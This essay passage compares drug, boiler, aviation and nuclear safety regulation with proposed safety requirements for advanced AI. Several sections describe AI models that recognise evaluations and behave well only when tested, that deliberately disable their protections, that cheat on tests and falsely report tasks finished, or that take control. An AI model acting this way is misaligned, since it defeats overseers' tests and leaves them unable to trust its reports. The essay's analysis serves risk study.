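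The FDA has been in some disorder. In November 2025, Prasad and Makary used another journal article to propose a "plausible mechanism" route for treatments tailored to patients with rare genetic diseases, where randomized trials may not be feasible. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reported complaints that this plan was unclear and that the one-trial policy clashed with recent rejections. By July 2026 Makary had left, and his acting successor was retreating from policies Makary had issued in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*. On December 1, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported another acting chief. Gelman and colleagues also mention a survey of 912 applications in which the FDA did not consistently cite its own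 earlier reasoning. The reasons for the FDA's rules are a better guide to what competent people would require than the rules in force this year.

### Covid-19 and the case for speed

Scientists designed Moderna's Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorized the first vaccines that December. Much of the time in between went into phase 3 trials, in which researchers gave tens of thousands of volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and waited for enough of them to catch the virus in daily life. In a human challenge trial, researchers infect the volunteers on purpose, so they need far fewer people and can get an answer in weeks. By the spring of 2020, some bioethicists and scientists, and thousands of would-be volunteers, were calling for such trials. Many people still think a competent civilization would have run them early.

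The arithmetic for deliberately exposing volunteers to the virus looks strong. Suppose researchers expose 100 young people, half of them vaccinated, and half of the unvaccinated group catches the virus. About 25 unvaccinated volunteers would be infected, along with two or three vaccinated ones if the vaccine is 90 percent effective. If one infection in 10,000 is fatal at that age, the chance that the trial kills anybody is about 0.3 percent. In December 2020, Covid was killing more than 10,000 people a day by official counts.

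Britain did run a challenge study. In early 2020, the government's vaccine taskforce commissioned a consortium to build the capability to run one, according to *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. The first of 36 healthy volunteers, aged 18 to 30, entered the study in March 2021. *Human SARS-CoV-2 challenge uncovers local and systemic response dynamics* reports that, as precautions, the researchers screened out anyone with risk factors for severe disease and put the smallest dose they could measure into each volunteer's nose. The volunteers then spent at least two weeks in quarantine.

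Killingley and colleagues reported the main results in 2022. They excluded two volunteers who turned out to have antibodies already, and 18 of the remaining 34 became infected. None fell seriously ill. Sixteen had mild or moderate symptoms, and 15 lost some of their sense of smell, a few for months. The researchers tested everyone's thinking for about a year. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* reports that the infected volunteers did slightly worse than the others, though none of them had noticed a lasting problem.

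Opponents of challenge trials had worried about this sort of harm. In 2020 nobody knew the long-term effects of the virus and there was no reliable treatment, so volunteers could not know what they were agreeing to. Chiu and Hampshire (2025), in *Response to comment about article ‘changes in memory and cognition’*, answered ethical criticism by pointing to the World Health Organization framework they had followed and to extensive public consultation. Those steps show care, but volunteers still could not have learned their risks from them. A better reply is that people may knowingly accept an uncertain risk for others' benefit, as nurses on Covid wards did.

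Opponents also doubted that challenge trials would save much time. A trial in healthy 25-year-olds can't show whether a vaccine protects 80-year-olds, and a trial of 100 volunteers will almost never reveal a side effect that strikes one person in 10,000, so regulators would probably have wanted a large safety trial anyway. Factories could not make enough doses at first, so approving a vaccine a month earlier would not have prevented a full month's deaths. The British study's first volunteers arrived three months after Britain had begun vaccinating the public, and the study tested no vaccine. It was nevertheless the only challenge study set up and run during a pandemic, according to *Human challenge models for vaccine development*.

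Much of the delay came from having to prepare the virus, the wards and the procedures from scratch. A civilization that had long been competent would have had these ready, but competent people who took charge in March 2020 would still have had to prepare them, and might have saved only a few weeks or no time at all. The claim about challenge trials is a much more convincing criticism of the decades before the pandemic than of the people who had to deal with it.

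Other measures did save time. The American government paid companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, which risked only money and got vaccines to people sooner without lowering the requirement for approval. Russia also hurried, but it lowered the requirement, approving its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020 after testing it on 76 people. So competence can demand speed, and someone who thinks a competent civilization would spend decades on AI safety should say how it would shorten that time.

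### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Some people want governments to license powerful AI models as they license drugs. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for "earnest consideration" of such a system and lists preparations that governments should start now. In *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell thought that a simple copy of drug licensing would fit AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define exactly and partly because nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms.

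A drug trial is informative because patients are separate cases. If none of 3,000 patients has a fatal reaction, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, and if the drug is dangerous, the trial stops after a few people are hurt. An AI company can also find many common faults by starting with a few thousand users. But every copy of a model has the same defects, so a thousand copies are not a thousand independent cases. A small release also can't reveal what the model would do with opportunities that its first users never give it, such as control of a data center.

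Drug companies can recall a drug, though often after it has harmed many patients. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. By then it had probably harmed tens of thousands of Americans, but the harm stopped growing once people stopped taking the pills. A company can similarly switch off an AI model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that strangers have copied, and nobody could recall one that had taken control of the world.

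Drugs and AI models also differ in who bears the risk. In the calculation for pancreatic cancer, c₁ and c₂ both fall on patients with the disease. A dying patient may reasonably want to gamble on a doubtful drug, and she bears most of the risk herself. An AI model that goes badly wrong could kill people who never used it or agreed to the risk, so its users' enthusiasm is a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable.

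Safety tests can also give unreliable results. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites evidence that trivial changes of wording make leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. The paper proposes a process closer to aircraft certification than to drug approval, in which a public authority would set a maximum failure rate for a stated range of conditions and engineers would use random samples to check that the system stays below it. This seems sensible for the automatic braking system in the paper's demonstration. But the method treats failures as random accidents, so it would reveal little about a model that behaves well only during tests.

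A drug can't detect that it is being tested, but some other regulated products can. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and run cleanly only during them, and researchers caught the company by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. A language model might also behave differently during tests, even if nobody planned it. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell an evaluation from ordinary use.

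Suppose a regulator applies the approval rule for drugs to an AI model. It thinks the model is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous model would do 1,000 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. It should then approve the model only if the test results are at least 1,000 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. If a safe model passes 99 percent of the time, and a dangerous model that recognizes the test passes 90 percent of the time, a pass is only 1.1 times as likely for the safe model. Repeating the test would add very little evidence if the dangerous model recognized it every time.

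## What engineering codes require before operation

An accident with a boiler, airliner or nuclear reactor can kill dozens or thousands of people, including people who never chose the risk. Engineers can't test reactors by causing a few meltdowns, as doctors can test a drug on a few volunteers. Many governments therefore forbid people to operate such machines until somebody has shown, largely by calculation, that they are unlikely to fail. These rules are closer than drug licensing to what people who make the competence argument want for AI, and several contain exact numbers.

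### Boilers

When a steam boiler bursts, the hot water inside turns to steam almost at once and expands enough to demolish a building. Boilers burst thousands of times in the United States and Europe in the nineteenth century. Nearly all of these explosions attracted little attention beyond the places where they happened, according to a history of the boiler code by ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. One of the worst, in 1850, killed more than 60 people at a hat company in lower Manhattan, many of them young boys. Regulators adopted rules based on the ASME code only after another 65 years and thousands more explosions, according to ASME's *George Herman Babcock*.

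The explosion that did most to produce the code happened on March 20, 1905, at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The New England Historical Society recounts that the operators had shut down their new boiler, which needed maintenance after a hard winter, and were using an old one. The old boiler exploded at 7:50 a.m. The City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) describes how the roof and four floors fell on one another and trapped the survivors under timber and shoe machinery while the building burned. The disaster killed 58 people and injured 117. Investigators blamed a crack that an inspector could not have seen because it was inside a seam where two plates overlapped.

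Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, and other states began to write their own. Manufacturers did not want to build a different boiler for every state, so a common code suited them as well as the public. ASME started work on one in 1911 and published it in 1915 at 114 pages. Volunteers still write and revise it. The 2001 edition ran to more than 16,000 pages, and 49 states have made parts of the code law.

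Much of the protection comes from a design margin, which is the load that would break a part divided by the largest load the rules allow. For a thin cylindrical boiler without seams,

bursting pressure = strength of the steel × thickness of the wall ÷ radius.

A boiler with a radius of 30 inches and walls half an inch thick, made of steel that breaks at 60,000 pounds per square inch, should burst at a pressure of 1,000 pounds per square inch. The early code used a margin of 5, so the owner could run it at no more than 200 pounds per square inch. ASME has since reduced the margin to 3.5, which would allow about 286, because steel, welding and inspection have all improved. Better knowledge led engineers to require a smaller margin, and it might do the same for a more competent civilization.

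The safety margin covers weak plates, rust, faulty gauges and anything the engineers failed to think of. But they can choose a margin only because they know what makes a boiler burst and can measure it. An AI company can stop short of the level of ability it considers dangerous, but it has no formula for calculating that level or how far below it to stop.

### The one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft

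The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, sets a limit on each way that an aircraft's systems might fail. The worse the effect, the lower the limit. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these figures:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
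| Major | Much smaller safety margins, and possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to British regulators who were drawing up a standard for Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned as follows:

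1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10 percent of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems, so a new aircraft's systems should together cause fewer than one in 10 million hours.
3. Adding up every possible failure to check that total was impractical. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share.

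That gives

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

Only the accident rate came from accident records, and the regulators used the rate of their own time without asking what rate an ideal society would tolerate. The 10 percent was a rough estimate, and they assumed 100 possible failures to keep the paperwork manageable. If they had assumed 1,000, the limit today might be one in 10 billion. The FAA has kept the original limit because aircraft designed to it have proved acceptably safe.

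Engineers can't check such a limit by flying, because a fleet of 1,000 airliners, each in the air for 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to complete a billion hours. Instead, they measure how often the parts fail and calculate how often the failures would coincide. For example, an aircraft with two hydraulic pumps might crash only if both fail in the same hour. If each pump fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10 billion hours, which is ten times better than the limit. But if one pump failure in 100 comes from something that also stops the other pump, such as dirty fluid, both will fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often.

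For this reason the FAA tells manufacturers to look for shared causes, including fires, burst tires and a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. With a few narrow exceptions, it also forbids designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, no matter how unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. A design that meets the one-in-a-billion figure in calculations still doesn't pass if experience shows that the failure can happen. An AI company that uses one model to watch another has the same problem as the designer with two pumps. If it trained both models in similar ways, both might miss the same thing.

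Software doesn't fit this arithmetic well, because a programming mistake produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions occur, whereas a pump wears out at random. Aviation regulators therefore rely heavily on how a company develops its software. Levy and Perl describe the main standard, DO-178, under which developers must trace their work through the whole life of the software and show that the software performs its intended function. This works only if someone can write down what the software is supposed to do. Engineers can do that for an autopilot, but nobody has done it for an AI model that answers any question and carries out any office task. Levy and Perl also find that no major framework for governing AI specifies an acceptable probability of failure.

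### British limits for nuclear plants

In the 1980s Sir Frank Layfield led a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station in England. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear safety, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. Many experts thought the subject too difficult for the public. HSE published the levels anyway, invited comments, and then issued a revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992).

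HSE began with the risks people already ran. About 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk of death that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted, among them miners at the coal face and some roofers. HSE thought that the public, who had not taken a job at the plant, should face at most a tenth of that. It therefore considered a large industrial plant unacceptable if it exposed someone living nearby to a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year, about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Below 1 in a million a year, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, HSE considered the risk broadly acceptable and would not expect the operator to spend more on reducing it. After another inquiry, it adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year for new nuclear stations.

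Between the two limits, an operator must keep reducing the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", in the words of a 1974 law. British courts have read this to mean that the operator must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This is stricter than Hand's formula, which lets an owner omit any precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent.

Suppose a plant has 1,000 neighbors, and a new valve would cut each neighbor's annual risk of death from 5 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Over 40 years the valve would prevent 1.2 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £2.4 million. The operator could refuse to pay £3 million for the valve under Hand's formula, but would almost certainly have to pay it under the British duty. Even under the British duty, it could refuse to pay £100 million. The answer at £15 million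 is uncertain because no law defines "grossly disproportionate", as the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) acknowledges.

Accidents that kill many people have separate limits. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now does HSE's nuclear work, treats a site as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an accident killing 100 or more people is above 1 in 100,000. Inspectors keep pressing for improvements until the chance is below 1 in 10 million. HSE had reasoned that society might demand a lower risk where it had some choice about accepting it. London cannot avoid tides, and the designers of the Thames Barrier aimed only to keep the yearly chance of a flood overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. Britain can choose whether to build reactors, just as the world can presumably choose whether to build superintelligence.

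Some estimates of the danger from AI exceed even the limit for one individual. A 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone over the next 20 years puts each person's risk at about 1 in 200 a year, which is 50 times what a British factory may impose on its neighbors. Anyone who believes that estimate could condemn the AI race without imagining a better civilization. The weak point in this argument is the estimate, which is mostly a judgment about something that has never happened. HSE warned that even its figures for reactors were very rough, though they came from detailed studies of pumps, pipes and operators.

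### When the duty becomes a ratchet

Britain has not completed a nuclear power station since Sizewell B in 1995. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under the economist John Fingleton, attributes this partly to how companies and regulators apply the duty of reasonable practicability. The taskforce thought they sometimes applied it so that plants had to keep getting safer even when the benefit was negligible. For example, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's target for the public's radiation dose from a nuclear site is less than a hundredth of what the average person in Britain receives each year from all sources.

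At Winfrith, a former reactor site, contractors had been removing asbestos for four years under an approved plan when responsibility passed to different regulators, who withdrew approval. The site's operator had to obtain another license, although its contractor already had one. The change did not affect how anyone did the work, but it took a year and cost about £8.5 million. Another company told the Taskforce that it had given up a faster and cheaper construction method partly because the regulator would not have liked it, but the regulator said that nobody had asked.

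Delay also harms people, though they are as hard to identify as patients who die waiting for a drug. According to the Taskforce, one of the reactors under construction at Hinkley Point could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. Regulators cannot consider this when deciding how much more safety to demand from a particular plant. The Taskforce's examples show that a strict requirement can be a mistake, and that people inside the system may find it hard to correct. But the Taskforce was looking for ways to build faster, and its examples don't prove that most of the extra safety was wasted.

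The government accepted the Taskforce's recommendations in principle and promised to define the disputed terms. By September 2026, some of the definitions were more than 90 days late, and only 10 of the 47 recommendations had progressed significantly (Wangmo 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). American regulators are going further, with a proposal to drop a similar duty that has stood for 50 years, as part of an effort to revive nuclear energy and power data centers for AI (Brumfiel 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). A call to regulate AI like nuclear power is therefore unclear unless it specifies which version of nuclear regulation it means.

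### Safety cases and how they fail

A British nuclear operator must also produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe. For example, the operator might claim that a leak of cooling water will not melt the reactor's core, because either of two pumps can replace the water and no single fault can stop both. Its evidence would include tests of the pumps and drawings of their separate power supplies. An inspector can challenge any part of this. Britain extended the method to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

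Safety cases are attractive for new technologies, and some people have proposed them for AI, because the developer can argue that a design is safe even if no existing rulebook covers it. The developer also has to persuade the inspector, so an unconvinced inspector doesn't have to find the fault. But ONR warns in its draft that producing a safety case does not make a plant safe, and two air disasters illustrate why.

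In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently finished a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed this danger and left many of the hazards it listed without a proper assessment. Neither the defense ministry's staff nor their independent adviser stopped it. In his view, everyone had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to complete.

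The Nimrod safety case was supposed to test whether the aircraft was safe, but the people who prepared it already believed it was. An AI company that announces a release date before finishing its tests may read the results with the same assumption about its model. The problem continued after Haddon-Cave's review. In 2025 the Taskforce found that nuclear safety cases had become so long and technical that readers might miss what mattered, and that consultants who profited from the complexity wrote much of them.

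Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots, using a reading from only one sensor at a time. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction and correct it within seconds, so they rated the malfunction as major in ordinary flight and hazardous in some extreme maneuvers, but never catastrophic. If they had rated it catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prevented them from relying on one sensor. Bad readings set off the software on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

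The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees. During development Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft did not know. Delegation was reasonable in some ways, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any official could, and flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on people like them. But they were also under pressure to catch up with a rival and keep to a schedule. AI companies are under similar pressure, and the gap in expertise between them and their governments is probably wider.

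Levy and Perl cite a record of no commercial crashes attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. The 737 MAX crashes are compatible with that record because MCAS did what its specification called for. The specification was wrong, so checking the software against it more carefully would not have prevented the crashes. Even with its one-in-a-billion limit, the FAA was still learning from crashes. Congress changed the law in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 guidance carries out the new requirement that manufacturers clearly document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond.

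### Which of these conditions AI meets

Engineering codes weaken the objection that the competence argument fails because its civilization is imaginary. British inspectors can refuse to let a company run a reactor, and they don't need exceptional virtue or intelligence to do it. The people who wrote the rules used round numbers, guessed at some inputs and were sometimes protecting a market. If flawed institutions can produce useful requirements for boilers, the shortcomings of today's governments don't prove that they could never produce useful ones for AI.

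The harder condition to meet is a record of failures. Boilers exploded for a century before the ASME code, and the shoe factory's neighbors survived and demanded a law. AI companies have plenty of evidence about ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and false reports that a task is finished, and regulators could similarly write rules from that evidence. There is no comparable record of AI systems taking control of the world, and people might not survive the first takeover.

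Nuclear regulation is a better precedent because HSE set limits on accidents much worse than any that Britain had experienced. In 1988 it calculated that the chance of a large release of radiation from a modern reactor was about 1 in a million a year. It then allowed for a chance up to ten times higher, to cover human error and anything else its analysts could not quantify. But those analysts could base their estimate on how often valves stick and pipes crack. Nobody has equivalent failure rates for a takeover by AI, so nobody knows whether to correct an estimate by a factor of ten or a thousand.

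The technology also has to change slowly enough for somebody to write a code for it. ASME took about four years to write its first edition, from 1911 to 1915, and boilers changed little in that time. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that rapid change has prevented a stable scientific consensus on the most capable AI systems. Most existing standards for managing AI risks predate these systems and address narrower ones. A committee that worked at ASME's pace would publish rules for models that companies had already replaced. It could still write rules that don't depend much on the design, such as who must report an accident and who may inspect the company.

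A boiler or a reactor also has no aims. HSE worried most about failures in which people disabled several protections at once, as operators did before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and these were mistakes. A capable AI system with the wrong aims might disable its protections deliberately, and might choose to do so when they mattered most. Engineers can't treat those failures as random and multiply their probabilities, as they do for two independent pumps.

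ONR's draft allows inspectors to concentrate on how much harm an accident could do when they are unsure how likely it is. This principle supports the case for strict AI requirements even without a reliable estimate of the danger, but it doesn't establish how strict they should be.

The draft also covers existing plants that fail the standard. An old plant above the limit for unacceptable risk may keep running only if its operator shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further in the short term, and has a plan to reduce it as soon as it can. Otherwise inspectors should consider closing the plant or restricting what it does. They should be suspicious if an operator excuses a high risk as temporary and then keeps extending the period. Real regulators therefore separate the verdict from the directive, as Karnofsky does. An AI company might compare itself to the old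 plant, arguing that it inherited a dangerous race and is doing what it can. The comparison works better for the models it already runs than for the larger one it is about to train. A British company that proposed a new reactor above the limit could not expect a license just because its competitors were building worse ones.

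## Requirements proposed for advanced AI

Engineers could start from accident records when setting safety limits for boilers and airliners, but no such records exist for superintelligence. People who propose requirements for it usually ask for one of four things: a very low chance of catastrophe, a much better science of AI, the agreement of scientists and the public, or institutions able to handle the technology. A project could have any of these without the others. A requirement also has to be verifiable, and some of these are far easier to verify than others.

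### A low chance of catastrophe

Physicists designing the first atomic bomb at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski and colleagues concluded that it was unreasonable to expect this, but they admitted that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than they had assumed, and they wanted more work on the question. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their argument convincing but points out that it gives no probability and no way to derive one.

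In 1959 Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent could not see how any calculation had produced such a figure. He asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the theoretical work, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe also told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that his only worry at the first test was that the bomb might fizzle. Kent infers that Compton did give Buck the figure, because he apparently never corrected her account. A 2025 newspaper article, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine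 times smaller.

Whatever its origin, the figure shows how much risk one responsible person thought acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Robert Oppenheimer felt they had to continue because Germany might build a bomb first. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test in July 1945. Only a few physicists with access to secret work could check the argument, and everyone else bore the risk without knowing about it.

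The next important case was more public. In 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started a new particle collider, some people worried that it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger. They had theoretical reasons to think it impossible, but they also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. One group, Dar and colleagues, used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the chance of quickly destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years.

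Dar and colleagues called this bound safe and stringent. Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 deaths. He argued that the American government would never have authorized the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of the expected number of deaths. The leader of a European safety panel called this multiplication "absurd". But Dar and colleagues had written that the collider could run safely for 500 million years, and over that time their bound allows a better than even chance of destroying the Earth. The other group, Busza and colleagues, wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticized it.

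These figures are upper bounds, and Kent stressed that the true risk might well be zero. He asked whether the bounds alone could reassure anyone. To work out how low a bound would need to be, he started from British rules on nuclear waste, which set a limit of one in a million a year on the risk of killing about five people. For an event that would kill everyone, the same expected number of deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. If humanity might otherwise last a billion years, extinction would also prevent about 10 million times as many future lives as there are people today, and counting those lives lowers the limit to 1 in 10²² a year.

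Kent considered the objection that he had counted the experiment's possible harms and ignored its benefits. He thought this partly fair, but replied that benefits could only justify a risk, not make it negligible. The objection is much stronger for AI, because AI's benefits might be large enough that someone who counted only people now alive, and saw no safer way to get those benefits, would accept a considerable risk.

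### When the safety argument may be wrong

A calculated probability also assumes that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the number is very small. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

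P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000.

The risk is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who gave probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ when discussing a later collider. Anyone's chance of being wrong is too high for the difference between that and one in a billion to matter.

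The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics but had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them.

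The collider argument also had a flaw. In 2005, five years after the Brookhaven collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could be alive to observe a destroyed Earth, so our planet's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected argument gave a bound even lower than the original. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, which is why the formula needs P(X | not A) as well as P(not A).

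Using several independent arguments can reduce the danger from a flaw in any one of them. Physicists did so when assessing the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which some people feared would create dangerous black holes. Theory predicts that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they don't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have left charged ones inside the Earth without destroying it. Even if they can lose their charge, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues admired this approach but still thought the collider's safety report should not settle the question. If people would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance that the report's argument was flawed was 1 in 10,000, readers would need a reason to put the chance of disaster, given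 a flawed argument, below 0.15 percent.

A flawed safety argument is probably much more dangerous for AI than for a particle collider. If the argument for a collider's safety fails, disaster remains unlikely, because it still requires several strange things to be true. Many researchers would put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more if the argument for a superintelligent system's safety fails. At 10 percent, a company that calculates a risk of one in a billion, using an argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, faces an overall risk of about 1 in 10,000. To bring that down to 1 in 100 million with a single argument, the company would need one with less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being wrong.

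Some people object that this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can be perfectly sure that doing so won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for this to happen, so dropping the pencil is no more likely to end the world than holding on to it. A related worry is that anyone could block any project by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny.

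### Russell's limit and Tegmark's constant

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and coauthor of the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a numerical limit on the risk of extinction. He told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives one in a million for a meltdown and one in 100 million for extinction, which Koch compares to the risk from an asteroid. A limit based on asteroid risk would let a technology add about as much danger as nature already does, but one based on meltdowns should be much stricter, since extinction would kill millions of times as many people as most nuclear accidents.

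The table lists the highest risk of global catastrophe that each person or group treated as acceptable, and the average number of deaths that risk would mean for today's population of about 8 billion.

| Who | Highest acceptable chance | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, in remarks they later withdrew | About 1 in 10,000 over ten years | 800,000 |
| Compton, as Buck reported him | 3 in a million for the bomb project | 24,000 |
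| Dar and colleagues | 2 in 100 million over ten years | 160 |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 8 to 80 |
| Kent, counting people now alive | 1 in 10¹⁵ a year | Fewer than one in 100,000 years |

Russell and Kent both reasoned from nuclear safety rules, but their limits differ by a factor of at least a million, so "treat AI like nuclear power" does not determine a number. The difference hardly matters for judging today's AI race. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That is about 1 percent a year, which is far above every limit in the table and is a million times Russell's looser limit if that limit also applies to a single year.

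In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell says governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each kind of consequence. He wants developers to prove that the risk of losing control of a system is below the limit before they release it. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, also wants AI companies to calculate that risk, which he calls the "Compton constant". PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that he calculated it at 90 percent and wants several companies to agree on a method so that their results create political pressure. An agreed method would at least force the companies to publish their assumptions.

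Nobody has such a method yet. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that nuclear engineers' methods depend on listing the ways a system might fail, and that general-purpose AI can fail in too many ways to list. After a workshop with 22 experts, they found no consensus on what the best available methods are, even though European rules tell companies to use them. Sebastian Benthall, a sceptic, raises a more basic objection in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026). A standard formula multiplies the probability of a hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. Benthall objects that people who warn of extinction give the hazard simply as "AI", which is far too vague for such a calculation.

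Russell would require a developer to prove that the risk from its system is below one in 100 million. An inspector could not check such a number for a hazard this vague. But the burden of proof is on the developer, who cannot meet it without specifying the hazard. In practice, the limit would ban superintelligence until researchers understood it well enough to calculate the risk.

### Scientific understanding

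Some people ask for that understanding directly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that superintelligence would cause human extinction if anyone built it with current techniques and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four of their colleagues (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), summarizes the case that developers are not ready. An AI model's behavior comes from billions or trillions of numbers, which an automated process adjusts until the model performs well. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to know what the model is aiming at, or change them by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers also cannot reliably do easier things, such as stopping users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers,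 or stopping models from cheating on tests and lying about it.

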